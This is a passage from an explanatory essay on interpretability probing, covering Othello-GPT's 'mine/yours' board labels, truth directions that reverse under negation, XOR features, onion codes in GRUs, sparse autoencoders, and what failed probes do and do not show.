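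Comparing the two sets of probes could show whether the network stores each piece's owner or its color. The direction that separates a white pawn on e4 from a black one should reverse between White's turns and Black's if the network stores owners, and stay the same if it stores colors. Training a single probe on all moves, once with each labeling, would also distinguish the two, but Karvonen reports neither comparison.

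It isn't obvious whether relabeling chess pieces as "mine" and "theirs" would help a linear probe. In Othello one detector can serve both players, but in chess the two players' pawns move in opposite directions, so a detector for "my pawn on e4 can advance to e5" is right only for White. Chess pieces also keep their color all game, while their relative labels switch every move. But knights and rooks move the same way for both players, and nobody may move an opponent's piece, so "mine" is of some use to a network.

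Karvonen showed that the networks use what the probes read. In 5,000 positions, Karvonen found the piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. Without the edit, about 41% of the network's moves were legal on a board with that piece removed. With the edit, 90.4% were legal for the smaller network and 92.0% for the larger. These directions came from the same split probes, so the edits don't settle the question of labels either.

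### When "not" reverses a truth probe

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) looked for a direction in language models that separates true statements from false ones. It used simple sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and versions containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that an earlier truth probe failed on negated sentences.

The algebra from Othello explains how this can happen. For a sentence about a city and a country, let

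- t = +1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false
- n = +1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it contains "not"
- a = +1 if the city is in the country and −1 if it isn't

Then t = a · n, which gives the same table as before.

| | City and country match (a = +1) | No match (a = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Affirmative (n = +1)** | "Paris is in France": true | "Paris is in Japan": false |
| **Negated (n = −1)** | "Paris is not in France": false | "Paris is not in Japan": true |

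Truth corresponds to a disc's color, the match to its owner, and "not" to the turn. In affirmative sentences, truth and the match are always equal, so a probe trained only on those may learn the match instead of truth. If it does, it will get almost every negated sentence wrong.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this reversal in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer language model. They trained probes on affirmative sentences and evaluated them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 for guessing). From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes' AUROC was close to 1 on affirmative sentences and close to 0 on negated ones.

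In those layers, relabeling works as it did for Othello-GPT. If you relabel the negated sentences by whether the city and country match, every label flips and the score goes from near 0 to near 1. Only the researcher's label was wrong, because the probe had found something that the model represents consistently.

### Where truth differs from color

The likeness ends in the middle layers, where the same probes begin to work on negated sentences without any relabeling. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, account for this with two directions. One follows truth in every sentence. The other follows truth in affirmative sentences and reverses in negated ones, so in the city sentences it follows the match. If g and q are these two directions, an activation is roughly

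x = t·g + a·q + r

where r is everything else. In affirmative sentences a = t, so the average true sentence differs from the average false one by 2(g + q). In negated sentences a = −t, and the difference is 2(g − q). Suppose a probe has learned the direction g + q from affirmative sentences. The gap between its average scores for true and false negated sentences is

2(g − q) · (g + q) = 2(|g|² − |q|²)

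The probe gets negated sentences backward if q is longer than g. It can't separate them if q and g are equally long, and it gets them right if g is longer.

This matches what Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, affirmative and negated sentences separated into true and false along opposite directions. Further on, the two directions were at right angles, and in later layers they lined up. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation between true and false sentences each direction explained. At layer 7, q explained about 38% and g about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and after that g explained more than q. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of truth.

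Othello-GPT never reaches the later stage for color, because it has little reason to compute the product.

So training on mixed data has opposite effects in the two cases. A linear probe for color works on Black's turns alone and fails when White's turns are added. A linear probe for truth may fail when trained only on affirmative sentences and improve when negated ones are added, since g is the only direction that keeps its sign. Marks and Tegmark kept the labels "true" and "false" throughout and found that adding negated city sentences to the training data improved their probes on other topics, mostly on other negated sentences.

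Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal* describes a classifier that estimates both directions from labeled sentences. It was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate at detecting lies that a language model told in more realistic conversations, where ordinary logistic regression was 79% accurate. This fix separates truth from grammatical polarity (whether the sentence contains a negation) rather than replacing the label.

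Later work reproduces the reversal but finds that it depends on the model. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a direction to affirmative sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. That direction scored 0.981 on affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, where a general truth direction scored 0.954. Vicidomini also found the strongest direction in the differences between paired true and false sentences of both kinds, without using the polarity labels. It was almost parallel to q (a cosine of 0.959) and nearly perpendicular to g (0.157). A researcher who assumed that the strongest direction represented truth would therefore have picked the wrong one.

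*Represented but misread* (2026) reports the same reversal in OLMo 2 and Apertus before they were trained to follow instructions. It measures separation by d′, which is zero at chance and negative when a probe has the sign wrong. Probes trained on simple statements scored −1.28 and −1.43 on negated ones, and +0.69 and +3.05 after supervised fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, both models also answered "False" to almost every negated statement, although the study did not test whether each answer followed the probe's direction. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged negated statements perfectly.

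This supports the hypothesis in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that success across negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. The study counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient threshold for accuracy but a sensible one for detecting a reversed sign.

It also makes sense that a model would learn the match before it learns truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2025) found that toy networks learned individual factual associations within a few training steps but took much longer to separate true from false linearly.

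Contexts other than negation can also reverse a probe. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on a kind of deception called "expectation-inverted lying" scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each. The reversed score therefore meant that the first probe's training set had failed to isolate a general truth direction, not that the model lacked one.

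Even a direction that still works after all these changes might reverse in a context nobody has tried. A reader asked Bürger whether g was an elementary feature of the model or a mixture of others, such as truth combined with whether the text is in French. Bürger replied that a mixture was impossible to rule out, although the direction had continued to work on new topics, new sentence types and different punctuation.

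### Exclusive-ors with no obvious use

Computing whether a sentence is true is useful to a language model, but Samuel Marks later found linearly readable exclusive-ors that seem to have no use. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had suggested that language models often represent the exclusive-or of two features that they represent linearly. Marks found this so implausible that he ran experiments to refute it, but he reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) that Shah was right.

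Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of affirmative and negated sentences about cities, then took the activation vector at the final period from a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B. A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. It is hard to think of a use the model would have for this exclusive-or. Marks then subtracted each group's average activation from the affirmative and negated sentences. After that, a linear probe could no longer detect "not" on its own, but it could still detect the exclusive-or.

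So the model must add a joint term for "Alice" and "not", of the kind that Othello-GPT almost entirely lacks for disc color. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, linear probes still detected "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the exclusive-or of the two no longer exceeded the 75% that a single straight line can reach. The extra term therefore seems to come from what the model learned in training, not just from passing two features through many layers.

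In the replies, one commenter suggested interference. If the attention heads that fetch "Alice" also fetch "not", the two compete for attention, and the vector for "Alice" comes out slightly different when "not" is present. A probe can detect any consistent difference of this kind. Another commenter tested small random networks and found that exclusive-ors became readable only when the input held many redundant copies of each feature. Shah thought some exclusive-ors arise by accident and others are useful. For example, combining a feature with "not" may be what a model needs to handle negation.

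The effect may be weaker elsewhere. A commenter who tried the experiment with product reviews and a different model got at most 75% accuracy. Another reported that Pythia-70m, a very small language model, exceeded 75% only in its last layer and at one point in its training. If the commenters used logistic regression, though, even 75% could indicate a weak joint term, because without one such a probe does no better than chance.

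If joint terms are common in large models, a failure as clear as the one in Othello-GPT may be rare there. If Othello-GPT had stored the owner, the turn and their product, each along its own direction, linear probes would have read the color labels and the relative labels equally well, and nobody would have looked for better labels. The color probe would have been accurate without showing which categories the network uses to find legal moves.

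Interference may also explain why Othello-GPT has so little of this term. The term would appear if the network worked out a disc's owner slightly differently on Black's turns than on White's. But some of its attention heads attend to earlier moves based on whether the player whose turn it is made them, so these heads work the same way on both players' turns.

Readable exclusive-ors raise a second problem, a more general form of the truth reversal. Suppose a probe is trained to detect one feature on data in which a second feature never varies. That data doesn't distinguish the first feature from the exclusive-or of the two, so the probe learns a mixture of both directions. When the second feature changes, the exclusive-or flips relative to the first feature. If the two directions are equally strong, they cancel and the probe performs at chance.

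Real probes often generalize better than that. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on sentences beginning with "Alice" worked well on those beginning with "Bob". Marks and Shah both thought models represent basic features more strongly than exclusive-ors. In plots of the activations, "Alice" and "not" each lined up with one of the three directions of greatest variation, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth direction.

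*Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network in which a linear readout can recover both a basic feature and an exclusive-or, but the exclusive-or requires larger weights. Based on the coefficients the paper reports, the weight vector for the exclusive-or is about 2.4 times as long. Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, so these probes tend to recover the basic feature.

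### A code that new labels do not fix

New labels help a linear probe when the network stores a feature as a direction but the old labels describe a different feature. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that store items by magnitude instead of direction.

They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single vector at each step. The task was to read up to nine tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. When reading ends, the vector has to hold the whole sequence. During repetition, the network receives each token it produces as its next input.

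The smallest networks used the same direction for a token wherever it appeared and marked its position by how far the vector extended along that direction. In a simplified version that the researchers built to illustrate the idea, each token counts 0.4 times as much as the one before:

h = E[first] + 0.4 · E[second] + 0.16 · E[third] + …

Here E[…] is the direction for a token. The sequence A, B, A gives h = 1.16·E[A] + 0.4·E[B]. E[A] has the largest coefficient, so the network outputs A and subtracts E[A]. That leaves 0.16·E[A] + 0.4·E[B], so the network outputs B next and subtracts 0.4·E[B]. The the remaining 0.16·E[A] gives the final A. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

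A linear probe with weights w can't peel. It computes

w·h = w·E[first] + 0.4 · w·E[second] + 0.16 · w·E[third] + …

Any weights that respond to an A in third place respond more than six times as strongly to an A in first place, so the probe can read the first token but not the later ones.

The researchers trained networks of six sizes. The table gives the accuracy of three kinds of probe on the two smallest and the two largest. The onion probe subtracts one token at a time, as the network does.

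| Numbers in the vector | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Onion probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1% | 2% | 92% |
| 64 | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 512 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Adding a hidden layer made the color probes for Othello-GPT accurate, but it barely helps here. Color can be computed from owner and turn with one multiplication, whereas reading the ninth token requires removing eight others first.

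Small networks do not always learn this code. Csordás and colleagues also trained GRUs that did not receive their own output while repeating the sequence, which made peeling impossible. With vectors of 64 numbers, these GRUs still solved the task, and a linear probe decoded their sequences with 89% accuracy.

The researchers tried new labels. They first looked for a separate set of directions for the token at each position, and tested it by swapping that part of the vector between two sequences. In networks whose vectors had 256 numbers, this produced the right output only 18% of the time. When they looked for directions for pairs of neighboring tokens instead, the figure rose to 97%. This looks like the Othello result, though the two figures aren't quite comparable, because the test for pairs changed one token at a time and the test for single tokens changed about half of them. In networks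 whose vectors had 64 numbers, neither labeling worked more than 1% of the time, but an edit that scaled each token's direction to suit its position worked 87% of the time.

In a strict sense, a linear relabeling exists even for the onion representation. In the simplified version, the amount of A in the vector is 1.16 for the sequence A, B, A and 1.4 for A, A, B. If the tokens' directions are independent, a linear probe could learn to predict that number exactly. But the number encodes all the positions where A occurs, so the probe would be linear only because the person reading its output would have to do the nonlinear step of decoding, for example, the third token. The labels "mine" and "yours" leave the reader much less to work out, and the network's own rules for legal moves apply to them directly.

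It is unclear how common such codes are. The onion suits a network that uses its items in a fixed order, but Csordás and colleagues note that it can't provide arbitrary access to stored items. Othello-GPT has to check squares all over the board to find each legal move, so an onion code would help it little. The researchers suspect that transformers could learn similar codes, since large language models represent very many features in a fairly small vector, but they did not test any.

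*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) also trained linear probes to read the number at each position of a short sequence from a network's final vector. The probes were nearly perfect on simple recurrent networks but less accurate at some positions on GRUs and LSTMs, which are also gated. Storage by size could produce that pattern, but so could other codes that linear probes decode poorly.

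## How can a researcher find the labels a network uses?

Nanda found the labels "mine" and "yours" through a clue from a single neuron. A researcher without that clue could have found them using only probes, by checking whether the direction for a label changes when something else about the board position changes.

### Splitting the data by context

The check has five steps.

1. Train a linear probe and a nonlinear probe on the same labels. If the nonlinear probe does much better, the label may depend on a context variable. Nanda and colleagues found such a gap for color in Othello-GPT.
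2. List whatever varies between examples and might change how the label relates to the stored information. For Othello, the list might include the player to move, the number of moves so far, whether anyone has passed, and how recently a square changed.
3. Divide the data by one of these variables and train a separate linear probe on each part.
4. Compare the directions that the probes learn.
5. If the directions are nearly opposite, swap the labels in one part and train a single linear probe on all the data.

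Nanda's odd-move and even-move probes were steps 3 and 4 for the player to move.

A cosine near 1 in step 4 means that the variable makes little difference, and a cosine near −1 means that it reverses the label. Unrelated directions would have a cosine near 0. Two probes for the same feature rarely have a cosine of exactly 1, because their weights also depend on noise in the training data. To see how high the cosine gets when the feature is the same, a researcher can split one context at random and compare probes trained on the two halves. A researcher can also run each probe on the other context, where it should get nearly every disc's color wrong if the label reverses.

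### A worked example

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first depends on the disc's owner, and the second depends weakly on its color. For one square, the average activations might be as follows.

| | Black disc | White disc | Black minus white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black to move | (2, 0.2) | (−2, −0.2) | (4, 0.4) |
| White to move | (−2, 0.2) | (2, −0.2) | (−4, 0.4) |
| All positions | (0, 0.2) | (0, −0.2) | (0, 0.4) |

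The cosine between the differences for the two players' turns is

(4 · (−4) + 0.4 · 0.4) / (4² + 0.4²) = −15.84 / 16.16 = −0.98

If the four kinds of position are equally common, pooling them averages the two differences. The 4 and the −4 cancel, leaving a difference a tenth as long as before.

How much this hurts a probe depends on the noise. Suppose activations are normally distributed around these averages, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. The best linear probe then gets 97.8% of colors right on either player's turns alone, but only 57.9% on all positions together. After relabeling, "mine" averages (2, 0) and "yours" averages (−2, 0), so one linear probe gets 97.7% right on all positions.

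The same arithmetic covers other angles. If the two differences have equal length L and a cosine of c, pooling leaves a difference of length

- L · √((1 + c)/2) with the original labels
- L · √((1 − c)/2) with the labels swapped in one context

At c = −0.98, these are 0.10L and 0.99L. At c = 0, both are 0.71L, so swapping labels doesn't help and the original label may work well enough. Truth directions in language models pass through c = 0 in the middle layers.

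### When the context is not on the list

The method can only test variables that somebody has thought of. Suppose a researcher splits the Othello data into early and late moves. Both parts still mix the two players' turns, so linear probes for color fail in both, and comparing their directions reveals little. The nonlinear probes still do much better in each part. That gap could mean that the list lacks the right variable or that the network stores the board nonlinearly, and the researcher can't tell which from this split.

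A variable that is only roughly right can still help. Suppose it matches the player to move 60% of the time. In the worked example, the two parts would then have differences of (0.8, 0.4) and (−0.8, 0.4). Both probes would be poor, but the cosine would be −0.6. A researcher who saw two poor probes pointing in largely opposite directions would have good reason to look for a better variable of the same kind.

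Some labels might reverse only with a combination of two variables. Splitting by either one alone would then leave the mixture in place, and a list of ten variables has 45 pairs to try. (With that many attempts, some split may appear to work by luck.)

Listing the variables to split by is much harder for language models. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a piece of information as factual at the start of a simulated conversation and as non-factual at the end, or the reverse. A researcher who trained a factuality probe on single questions would have little reason to list the stage of the conversation. Listing it might not be enough, because the changes mostly affect information relevant to the conversation, while representations of generic facts tend not to change. The paper suggests that the model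 may be playing a role that the conversation cues. If so, the variable to split by is the role, which is harder to measure than the number of messages.

### Learning directions without labels

A sparse autoencoder avoids the list, at least during training. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, give the standard version:

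f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is an activation vector and f is a long list of nonnegative feature activations. Each column of W_d is a unit vector. The autoencoder adds up these vectors, weighted by f, to produce x̂, its approximation of x. The two b terms are learned constants.

Training lowers the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖ + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term penalizes each active feature in proportion to its size, which pushes most features to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues used 4,096 or 8,192 features for activations of 512 numbers and trained on 300 million tokens.

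This loss doesn't include colors, moves or players. If Othello-GPT stores "D4 is mine" as a direction, researchers hope one of the learned directions will match it.

However, the penalty can favor a feature that combines several squares over one feature per square. Suppose "D4 is mine" and "E4 is mine" each add a vector of length 1 to the activation, and the two vectors are at right angles. When both statements are true, two separate features add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs a length of √2 to produce the same sum, so it adds only about 1.41. When discs often occur together, an autoencoder with spare features can therefore lower its loss by learning a feature for the combination.

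### What sparse autoencoders found in Othello and chess

In an early test in 2024, a sparse autoencoder found few of the labels. A researcher trained a new copy of Othello-GPT, along with linear probes and an autoencoder with 1,024 features. The probes detected 180 of the 192 combinations of a square with "empty", "mine" or "yours" at an AUROC above 0.9. Only 9 of these had an autoencoder feature that did as well, and those features only separated empty squares from occupied ones. Revising the autoencoder's design and moving to earlier layers raised the count to 33. The network had not trained for long and still made illegal predictions about 5% of the time, but another group got a similar result on the original network.

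Some features that failed this test were still easy to interpret. One responded when five neighboring squares in a line all held discs of the same color, which is the kind of combination the penalty encourages.

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, were more positive. They trained a smaller Othello network, with six layers and vectors of 128 numbers, and fitted autoencoders to the output of each attention layer and each MLP instead of the residual stream. This separates what each part of the network adds from what was already there. The features included "f-1 is opponent's piece", "e-2 is own piece", "c-3 is empty" and "b-3 is legal". They write that the method found every type of feature that earlier probes had found. This is a fairly weak claim, because one example is enough to establish a type, and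 they don't report how many squares had such features.

Karvonen and colleagues measured this with two scores. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on the original Othello-GPT and more than 500 on a chess network, and counted a feature as on when its activation exceeded some fraction of its maximum.

*Coverage* is the average, over all properties such as "there is a knight on f3", of the F1 score of the single feature that best detects each property. It is high only if the autoencoder has a separate detector for each piece on each square.

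*Board reconstruction* uses all the features together. On 1,000 games, the researchers noted which properties each feature predicted with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property held whenever any of the features noted for it fired, and computed the F1 score of the resulting boards. They did not score empty squares.

| | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction |
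|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The features of the best autoencoders contain most of the board state, but they represent it as combinations of pieces. A feature for "white pawn on e4, white knight on f3" can be right about both squares whenever it fires, which helps reconstruct the board. But it doesn't fire on boards with only one of those pieces, so it adds little to coverage.

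The Othello coverage score of 0.52 is misleadingly low. Cao and colleagues, who used the same scoring program, explain that it leaves out the 64 properties for empty squares but still divides by all 192. The highest possible score is therefore 0.667, and 0.52 corresponds to an average F1 of about 0.78 on the 128 properties included. The linear probes scored 0.99, so the same limit can't have applied to them.

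The untrained network's score needs a similar adjustment. Each player holds about 27% of the board on average, so a feature that always fired would have an F1 of about 0.42. The same ceiling lowers that to 0.28, about the same as the untrained network's 0.27.

It is easier in chess than in Othello to score well on reconstruction without capturing the board, because early in a game the move number alone reveals most of the pieces still on their starting squares. Karvonen and colleagues fitted an autoencoder to the chess network's first layer, where probes find little of the board. It scored 0.52 on reconstruction when they counted pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when they left those pieces out, as they did for the scores in the table.

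In November 2026, Cao and colleagues compared eight types of autoencoder on Othello-GPT, each with 8,192 features. They matched the autoencoders for sparsity, so that each used between 184 and 260 features at a time. Reconstruction scores ran from 0.46 to 0.94, so none beat the 0.95 from 2024, though some types might do better at another level of sparsity. Each also used roughly three to four times as many features at a time as the board has squares, so none represented the board as a simple list of squares.

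Lee and colleagues found more structure in the network by returning to labeled data. In their probe with shared parts, the lists of numbers for the 64 squares form a curved surface that shows the board's rows and columns, although the training labels didn't include which squares were neighbors. But Lee and colleagues had given the probe the relative labels from the start.

### Did any of them find "mine" and "yours" independently?

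The researchers in all of these studies already knew the relative labels and used them to interpret or score the features. The 2024 test that found 9 of 180 counted only matches with "empty", "mine" and "yours". In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) likewise selected features by how well they detected a player's own discs, the opponent's discs or empty squares, with a lower threshold of 0.7 AUROC.

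Du and colleagues also looked for features that matched whether a disc is "stable", meaning that nobody can flip it again, a property earlier probes had not tested. They found such features mostly in the second to fourth layers. But they had computed the stable discs first and then searched for matching features, and the results varied between training runs. They acknowledge that the features may represent simpler things, such as particular arrangements of edges and corners. For example, a corner disc is always stable, so a feature for "this corner is occupied" would detect its stability perfectly.

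Karvonen and colleagues come closest to an independent finding. They report that the features they could interpret usually represented the position relative to the player to move, as in "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". Their scores can't confirm this because they used only positions just before White's move, where "mine" always means white and both labelings give the same score.

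A fair test would score the same features on both players' turns with both labelings. Suppose a feature fires exactly when D4 is "mine". Its F1 is 1 as a detector of "mine" but about 0.5 as a detector of black discs, because it is right about half the times it fires and catches about half the black discs. Coverage would show this difference clearly, but board reconstruction might not, because it counts a property as present when any one of several features fires. For example, a feature for "mine, with Black to move" and another for "yours, with White to move" would together find every black disc.

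He and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence, based on how features combine. In one game, they traced a feature that describes several squares after move 8, which White played. One attention head supplied information from features at move 6, also White's, and another supplied information from features at move 7, which was Black's. They use "mine" for the player who has just moved, which only swaps the names "mine" and "opponent's." Information from move 6 kept its label, while discs that counted as "mine" at move 7 counted as the opponent's at move 8. They also examined a head that attends to the opponent's moves, and traced its attention to the position in the move list and to features that record who made each move. From this, someone who knew only the color labels could have worked out that the network's labels switch every turn. However, the example covers only one game, and the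 three largest contributions made up only a small part of the feature's activation.

An autoencoder finds directions but doesn't name them, so a researcher has to work out what each one represents by looking at the boards where it is most active. For "D4 is mine", D4 would hold a black disc on about half of those boards and a white one on the rest, and the researcher would still have to notice that the disc's color matches the player to move. Nanda had to notice the same thing about the neuron in layer 5. An autoencoder would have given more chances to notice it, since dozens of its features might have had the same pattern.

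One feature in the chess network suggests that the network may label squares relative to the player to move, in addition to labeling pieces "mine" and "yours". The feature fired for a knight on e2 when Black was to move and for a knight on e7 when White was to move. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it detects an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back row. Labeling squares this way would let one detector serve both players' pawns, even though they move in opposite directions. The interpretation rests on a few example positions, but it is easy to test. If the network uses these labels throughout, a linear probe trained on both players' turns should do better when the squares are mirrored on Black's turns than when they are not.

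### Are they better than plain probes once the labels are known?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on language models using 113 yes/no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between "yes" and "no" examples and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared this with five ordinary methods trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

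The researchers then tested whether adding the autoencoder to the available methods helped. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered the average test score. It brought no meaningful gain when training examples were scarce or one answer was rare. When some training labels were wrong, or the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, it did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison. The researchers had expected the autoencoder to help under these harder conditions, because using a small set of meaningful features should reduce overfitting.

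In a chess network, edits along linear probe directions also led to legal moves more often (88% of the time) than edits based on autoencoder features (41%).

These comparisons start from existing labels, so they don't measure how well autoencoders suggest new ones. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried more exploratory uses, such as finding mislabeled examples and misleading patterns in a dataset. The autoencoders worked, but simple methods applied to the original activations found similar things.

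Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal moves without labels by measuring how far Othello-GPT's activation vector shifts from one position to the next, since these shifts tend to be unusually small around an illegal move. The detector's AUROC rose modestly, from 0.68 on the original activations to 0.75 on the features of the best autoencoder. The linear probe for illegal moves described earlier reached 0.94.

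## What does a failed linear probe show about absence?

A failed linear probe shows that one kind of classifier could not predict one set of labels from one set of activations. Changing any of these can change the outcome. On Othello-GPT, linear probes succeeded once researchers changed the labels or kept only one player's turns, and nonlinear probes succeeded with the original labels. The nonlinear probes' accuracy also depended on the layer and the amount of training data.

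A probe can also miss information stored at a different position in the sequence. Li and colleagues probed the vector at the latest move, but a network could in principle keep some facts only in the vectors at earlier moves, with attention heads copying them forward when needed.

The amount of data matters most for subtle labels. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a study of probes for social bias in language models, treats probing as a problem of statistical power, because a small sample can miss a real but weak signal. At the sample sizes typical of a bias audit, nonlinear probes did worse than linear ones on real activations, presumably because they had more parameters to fit with the same few examples.

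*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) reports a null result from testing whether a language model's activations contain the path the model did not choose in a small symbolic world. Sion fixed the first probe and its success criterion in advance and ran it once on a sealed test set. It scored 2.0% on pairs of worlds, against 19.5% for a baseline that saw only the text and the model's choice. In a later, redesigned experiment, accuracy was 52.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Other probes in that experiment had found what they were supposed to find, so the apparatus worked. Sion still declines to conclude that the model has no such representation, because a failed test supports conclusions only about the instrument and the cases tested.

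### Four claims that people draw from a null

"The probe failed" can turn into any of four claims:

1. A linear probe cannot read this label.
2. A stronger probe cannot read it either.
3. The network does not use the information.
4. The network does not represent the concept.

The 2022 linear result supported the first claim for color, but the same paper refuted the other three. Its nonlinear probes recovered the colors, and edits made through those probes changed the predicted moves. The full results gave no basis for concluding that the board was missing, and the dispute that followed was about how the model represented the board.

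Each further claim needs its own evidence. The second requires running the stronger probe, and the result covers only that probe. *PoolBench* (2026) did this with three language models and found that linear and nonlinear probes both scored near chance on its hardest concepts, which were mostly syntactic. It concludes that a more expressive probe would not have detected these concepts. That is reasonable for the probes it ran, but the benchmark combines the vectors from a whole text into one before probing. A concept represented at only one or two words may be easy to detect there but hard to detect in the combined vector.

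The third claim does not follow even if every probe fails, since the network may be able to use something that the probes can't read. For example, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) added "function vectors" to the activations of six language models to make them perform a task, such as giving a word's opposite. It also tried to read the right answer at each layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's own final linear step early. Steering often worked even when the logit lens didn't find the answer at any layer. The answer was readable but steering failed in only 3 of 72 cases.

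The fourth claim is the hardest to support because a concept can be labeled in many ways. For example, the contents of square D4 can be labeled by the disc's color or by whose disc it is.

### If only linear probes had been run

If Li and colleagues had stopped after the linear probes, their results would have seemed to confirm the "surface statistics" view they had set out to test. The network's top prediction was almost never an illegal move, and the probes could tell occupied squares from empty ones but did little better than chance on color. Li and colleagues could have concluded that the network tracks which squares are full and relies on a collection of correlations for the rest.

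*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that if all attempted probes fail, we have strong though defeasible evidence that the network holds neither the information we looked for nor a close correlate of it, and that the network probably relies on something like a look-up table. The strength of this evidence depends on which probes were tried. The imagined Othello study would have covered eight layers, two trained networks and 64 squares, but all of its probes would have failed for the same reason.

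Bayes' rule makes the problem explicit. A failure should change our mind only to the extent that this ratio differs from 1:

P(probe fails | network has a board) / P(probe fails | network has no board)

A linear color probe should have an error rate of about 26.6% both on a network that tracks only which squares are occupied and on one that stores a perfect board as "mine" and "yours". If we thought the second kind of storage likely, the probe's failure would be almost no evidence that the board state is absent.

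The usual way to check a probe's sensitivity is a positive control, a label the probe should be able to read. The linear probes would have passed a control that used occupancy, but occupancy does not reverse when the turn changes, so passing would not show that they could read labels that do reverse. A better control would be to build artificial activation vectors that store a board in several plausible ways and test which ones the probe can read. A linear color probe would have failed on the vectors that stored owner and turn, and the researchers would have known what they could be missing.

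Othello-GPT's behavior is also evidence about what it represents, since it could hardly have predicted so few illegal moves without tracking something equivalent to the colors. When a network does a task well but a probe can't find the information the task seems to require, it is reasonable to suspect the probe or its labels.

### Why ordinary information theory does not settle it

It might seem better to drop probes and ask directly how much information the activations carry about the board. The standard measure is mutual information. For a board B and an activation vector x it is

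I(B; x) = H(B) − H(B | x)

where H(B) is the uncertainty about the board and H(B | x) is the uncertainty left once we know x.

In Othello the moves determine the board. If no two lists of moves produce exactly the same vector, the vector determines the moves and therefore the board, so H(B | x) is zero and the mutual information is as large as it can be. The same is true of an untrained network, because random weights are very unlikely to send two different lists of moves to the same vector.

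Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved the corresponding result for BERT, an early language model. Setting aside rounding, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. They conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe available, since its loss gives the closest estimate of the mutual information. From this viewpoint, a probe that reads a label is no different from one that learns to work it out. They also conclude that probing may not be well-founded until someone defines what it means for information to be *easy* to extract.

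Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. The messages carry full information about the enemy's plans in the ordinary sense, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from them. So they measure information relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

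I_V(x → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | x)

Here H_V(Y | x) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach given x, where the loss is −log of the probability assigned to the right answer. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without x. The difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | x), is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. A linear probing experiment estimates this difference with V limited to linear probes.

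The four cases from the earlier derivation, with owner and turn each coded as +1 or −1 and all four equally common, give simple values:

| Label | Usable by linear probes | Usable with two hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Color | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Computation can't increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information. If the network multiplied owner by turn and wrote the product along a new direction, the linearly usable information about color would rise from 0 bits to 1, even though the vector already determined color.

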